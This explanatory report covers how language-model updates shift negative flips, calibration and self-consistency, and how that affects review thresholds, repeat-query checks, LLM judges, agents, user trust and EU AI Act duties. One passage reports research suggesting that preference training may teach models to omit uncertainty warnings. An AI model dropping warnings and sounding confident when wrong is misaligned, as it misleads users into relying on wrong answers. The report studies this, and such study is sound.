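Developers who can train a model may be able to prevent some negative flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied models with a task adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one task. When the general model changes, developers have to retrain the adapter.

They found many flips even when accuracy was almost equal. After the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all the questions flipped from right to wrong.

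The method starts with the new version's adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each token of the training text, it moves the adapter's probabilities toward those of the new version if the adapter's most likely prediction is correct, and toward those of the old version otherwise. The old version is not used after training, so users need only one model.

On HellaSwag, this lowered the share of negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10%, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, which would itself be expected to reduce flips. If flips had fallen in proportion to all wrong answers, their share would have dropped to about 7.8%, so higher accuracy could account for roughly 60% of the reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter gained accuracy by combining knowledge from both versions.

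The method worked less well when the new version was much more accurate than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 8 points, and the method slightly increased negative flips. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3 points. Phi 1 got only 3.4% of those problems right, so there was little reason to preserve its answers.

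Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where the new version replaces one wrong answer with another. They argue that users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so a new mistake can cause trouble even though accuracy stays the same. Their method reduced these changes for Llama and Vicuna, a family of models based on Llama.

An earlier method blends the weights of the two versions. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained a new text classifier starting from the old one, then set each weight to a mixture:

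blended weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

A larger α preserves more of the old classifier's answers, but too large an α loses the new classifier's gains in accuracy. In the experiments, a suitable α reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the improved accuracy. These experiments used classifiers that sort text into fixed categories, so the result may not carry over to models that write long answers.

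Neither method guarantees that self-consistency or calibration will stay the same. MUSCLE trains the new model to match the old one's probabilities more closely on some tokens, which could also preserve some of the old model's confidence, whether or not it was well calibrated. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't sample repeated answers or measure calibration, so a developer who uses MUSCLE still has to do both on the finished model.

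## What the shifts do to people and systems that rely on a model

Software that uses a model often has a fixed rule for deciding which answers a person should check. An update can make this rule fail without changing the model's accuracy, and the people checking the answers may not notice.

### Accepting confident answers without review

The company in the earlier threshold example accepts answers given with at least 90% confidence and passes the rest to staff. The table adds what its staff see before and after the update:

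| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted without review | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong answers among them | 30 (5%) | 160 (17.8%) |
| Answers passed to staff | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers among them | 170 (42.5%) | 40 (40%) |

After the update, staff have a quarter as much work, and the share of mistakes in the answers they see falls slightly. A manager who looked only at their workload and error reports would think the update was an improvement. To notice the extra 130 mistakes before customers do, the company has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. A sample of 100 would contain about 5 mistakes before the update and 18 after it.

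The update saves 300 reviews but lets those 130 mistakes through. If staff catch every mistake they see, the company loses money whenever an accepted mistake costs more than 2.3 times as much as a review.

A company could instead accept a fixed share of answers, starting with the most confident. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this works even with poor calibration, as long as confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. But the new version gives 900 answers the same 95% confidence, so a company that wanted to accept 600 would have to choose among them. A random choice would include about 107 mistakes, which is fewer than 160 but far more than 30, because the update also damaged discrimination.

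A shift toward underconfidence instead sends more answers to staff for review. If a new version gave the same answers as the old one but stated 85% confidence instead of 95%, no answer would reach the threshold and staff would have to review all 1,000. The extra work would be expensive, but the company would notice it on the first day.

### Checking an answer by asking again

Another common check is to ask the model the same question twice and accept the answer only if both replies match. Its value depends on how the model makes mistakes. Here are three hypothetical versions, each with 80% accuracy:

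- Scattered errors: the model always gets the same 800 questions right, and gives a different wrong answer each time to the other 200.
- Repeated errors: the model always gets the same 800 questions right, and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 200.
- Unstable answers: the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and its wrong answers never match.

The table shows what happens to the first answer to each question:

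| | Scattered errors | Repeated errors | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Right but flagged | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong and flagged | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If an update replaced scattered errors with repeated ones, pairwise agreement would rise from 0.80 to 1 and the check would no longer catch any mistakes. If it instead replaced scattered errors with unstable answers, the check could still catch every mistake but would also raise 160 false alarms.

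Real models mix these patterns, and the number of alarms is a poor guide to accuracy. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) ran nine open models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, a second query would have produced a different answer on about 46% of questions for Llama-3.1 8B and 17% for the much larger Llama-3.1 405B. Qwen2 7B had the lowest figure, under 8%, but its accuracy was also low. A company that switched to that model might mistake the small number of alarms for a sign of quality.

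Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods catch repeated errors. They asked four open models trivia and science questions, once at temperature zero and 15 times at 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted this as a repeated error. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from repeated errors and from varying ones. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

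| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Entropy's low score follows largely from its definition. If all the answers to a question match, entropy is zero, so a repeated error can't look more suspicious than a right answer. The other methods don't have this built-in limit, but they also did worse on repeated errors. The classifier did best, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

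Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Asking a larger model again would therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Because the study compared model sizes rather than successive versions, it only suggests what an update to a more capable model might do.

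A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a classifier on the second model's internal states. Combining the two classifiers improved detection of repeated errors for all four models. A larger second model from a different family gave the best results.

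Asking a multiple-choice question again with its options reordered can also help detect wrong answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The change in the model's probabilities detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the entropy of its first answer. Comparing the model with a more compressed copy of itself gave no clear improvement over entropy. But reordering requires an extra run, and sending the most uncertain questions to a larger model worked better for the same total computation.

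### Majority votes, judges and agents

An update can make products that take a majority vote less accurate, even when single answers stay as accurate as before. With the unstable version above, the right answer wins a vote among five samples 99.3% of the time, because the wrong answers never match each other. With the repeated-errors version, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. Replacing the unstable version with the repeated-errors one would lower voting accuracy by about 19 percentage points, and a benchmark that took one answer per question wouldn't show the drop.

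Similar problems arise when a model serves as a judge of other models' output. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of replies from two products, and the first product's reply is really better in 60 of them. The judge gets 80 of the 100 comparisons right:

- If its 20 mistakes occur at random, the first product wins about 56 comparisons. The margin is too small, but the right product still wins.
- If all 20 mistakes favour the second product, the first wins only 40 and appears to be worse.
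- If all 20 favour the first product, it wins 80.

Asking the judge repeatedly and taking the majority answer can remove random mistakes, but not a consistent preference. An update to the judge could therefore change which product wins, even if the judge is as accurate as before and neither product has changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated judge produces biased rankings and reports of improvement. They also warn that when developers train one model on another's output, the new model may learn from mistakes that the first one made with high confidence.

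Agents use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop, so mistakes can accumulate over several steps. Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must be right, and the agent acts without asking whenever its confidence is at least 90%. If each step behaves like an independent question from the 1,000-question example, the results are:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent never asks | 8% | 59% |
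| Share of those tasks with every step right | 77% | 38% |
| All tasks that go wrong without a question | 2% | 37% |

The new version is just as accurate at each step, but it finishes far more tasks without asking and gets most of them wrong. These figures only illustrate how quickly the effect can grow, because the steps of a real task aren't independent. One mistake can cause others, and an agent can sometimes correct an earlier one.

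### How people respond to expressed confidence

A person who reads every answer before acting on it can catch mistakes that an automatic rule would let through, but only if they can tell when to be suspicious.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' default explanations, the participants' estimates hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60). The models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, separated them much better (0.75 to 0.78).

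In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants most trusted answers that began with "I am sure", followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised their trust, but didn't help them recognise mistakes. An update that made a model wordier could therefore make people trust it more, even if its accuracy and stated confidence stayed the same.

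Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its token probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Participants' trust was better calibrated in these cases, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can find a better one, and participants often couldn't. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

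Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that hedged wording can improve people's answers. In their experiment, 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see answers with no hedging, answers that sometimes included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", or answers that sometimes included one such as "It's not clear, but…".

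Participants who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedging. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The effects of "It's not clear" were weaker and not statistically significant. A small change in a model's usual phrasing may therefore affect how people use its answers.

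Not all studies show that hedging protects people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. This is compatible with the other two studies, because people may trust hedged answers less but still too much. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

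They suggest that training could make this worse. In the data developers use for preference training, human raters tended to mark down texts that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on those ratings could learn to leave out warnings that would have helped its users.

### How people respond to conflicting answers

In an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the response included sources.

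These inconsistencies were within a single response, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a model gives a different answer the next day. Someone who asks only once can't see inconsistency between responses. With the unstable version above, two colleagues who asked the same question would get different answers 36% of the time, but each would see only one confident reply unless they compared answers.

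### Updates that break what users have learned

These four experiments varied what people read, not the version of the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied model updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They introduced the idea that an update should be compatible with users' experience of the previous version, because people learn over time when they can trust a system.

Suppose an employee uses a model that gets all 800 questions about refunds right and all 200 about tax wrong. The employee learns to look up the tax questions, so every customer gets the right answer. A new version has the same 80% accuracy, but makes 160 mistakes about refunds and 40 about tax. If the employee keeps looking up only the tax questions, 160 customers get a wrong answer. Even a version with 90% accuracy would leave 100 customers with a wrong answer if all its mistakes were about refunds.

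Bansal and colleagues tested updates on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary training didn't produce compatible ones. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors and lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. MUSCLE, the method for reducing negative flips in language models, has a similar aim.

Their tasks involved sorting cases into categories, which is simpler than answering open-ended questions. Users of a language model also learn from its tone, which an update can change too. If an old version hedged mainly when it was wrong and a new one never hedges, an employee who looks up only hedged answers will stop looking anything up. Measuring how quickly people notice such a change and adjust would require an experiment with real successive versions of a model.

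### Whether repeated errors are better than varying ones

Nalbandyan and colleagues call a model that makes the same wrong predictions each time "arguably preferable" to a less consistent one with similar accuracy. They assert this in their introduction but don't test it. The best argument for it comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who favor predictable failures because developers can find and repair them.

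Repeated errors are easier to find with an answer key. If a model gets a question wrong every time, a single benchmark run that includes the question will reveal the error. If the model gets it wrong on 20% of runs, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five, and ten runs will still miss it 11% of the time. A fix is also easier to confirm if the error used to occur every time.

A model that answers consistently also treats people with the same request equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Two customers with identical requests could then get different decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

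The argument against repeated errors is that they are hard to notice without an answer key, because neither asking again nor taking a majority vote reveals them. They also affect everyone who asks the question. If 1,000 people ask a model for a tax deadline that it gets wrong 20% of the time, about 200 of them get a wrong date, and some may discover the mistake by comparing answers. If the model always gives the same wrong date, all 1,000 get it, and comparing answers makes them more certain of it.

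The two sides are partly talking about different things. Rabanser and colleagues want a model to fail on the same tasks each time, while Tan and colleagues find errors very hard to detect when the wrong answers are identical. A model can fail on the same tasks without repeating the same wrong answers, as the version with scattered errors does. It always fails on the same 200 questions, so a developer with an answer key can find them, and it gives a different wrong answer each time, which lets a user without a key detect the problem by asking again. The argument for predictable failure therefore supports high outcome consistency, but gives only limited support to the claim that identical wrong answers are better.

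Which kind of error is better depends on the use:

- Repeated errors are easier to manage in a fixed task with a good answer key, such as reading the same fields from thousands of invoices. Developers can correct the errors they find and send the affected cases to staff.
- Varying errors are safer for questions that nobody has graded, as long as the system asks more than once and does something sensible when the answers differ.
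- If a system asks once and acts immediately, varying errors lose this advantage because there is no second answer to compare.

Some products need a model's answers to vary. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it suggested the same ideas every time. An update that made the tool more self-consistent would make it worse.

### Legal duties

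The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A provider would have difficulty meeting this requirement if it let an update lower a system's accuracy below the appropriate level.

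Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its requirements are less clear when an update changes self-consistency or calibration but not accuracy. The article doesn't mention calibration or say that a system must give the same answer to a repeated question. It does require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a regulator could interpret as covering large differences between runs. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but Article 15 doesn't require the same for calibration.

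Article 14 is more relevant to people's trust in a system. Kim and colleagues cite the draft version as a requirement to address overreliance. The final text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. An update that makes a model sound more certain without making it right more often would make this harder.

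These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

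Companies can already be liable for information their models give customers. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family.
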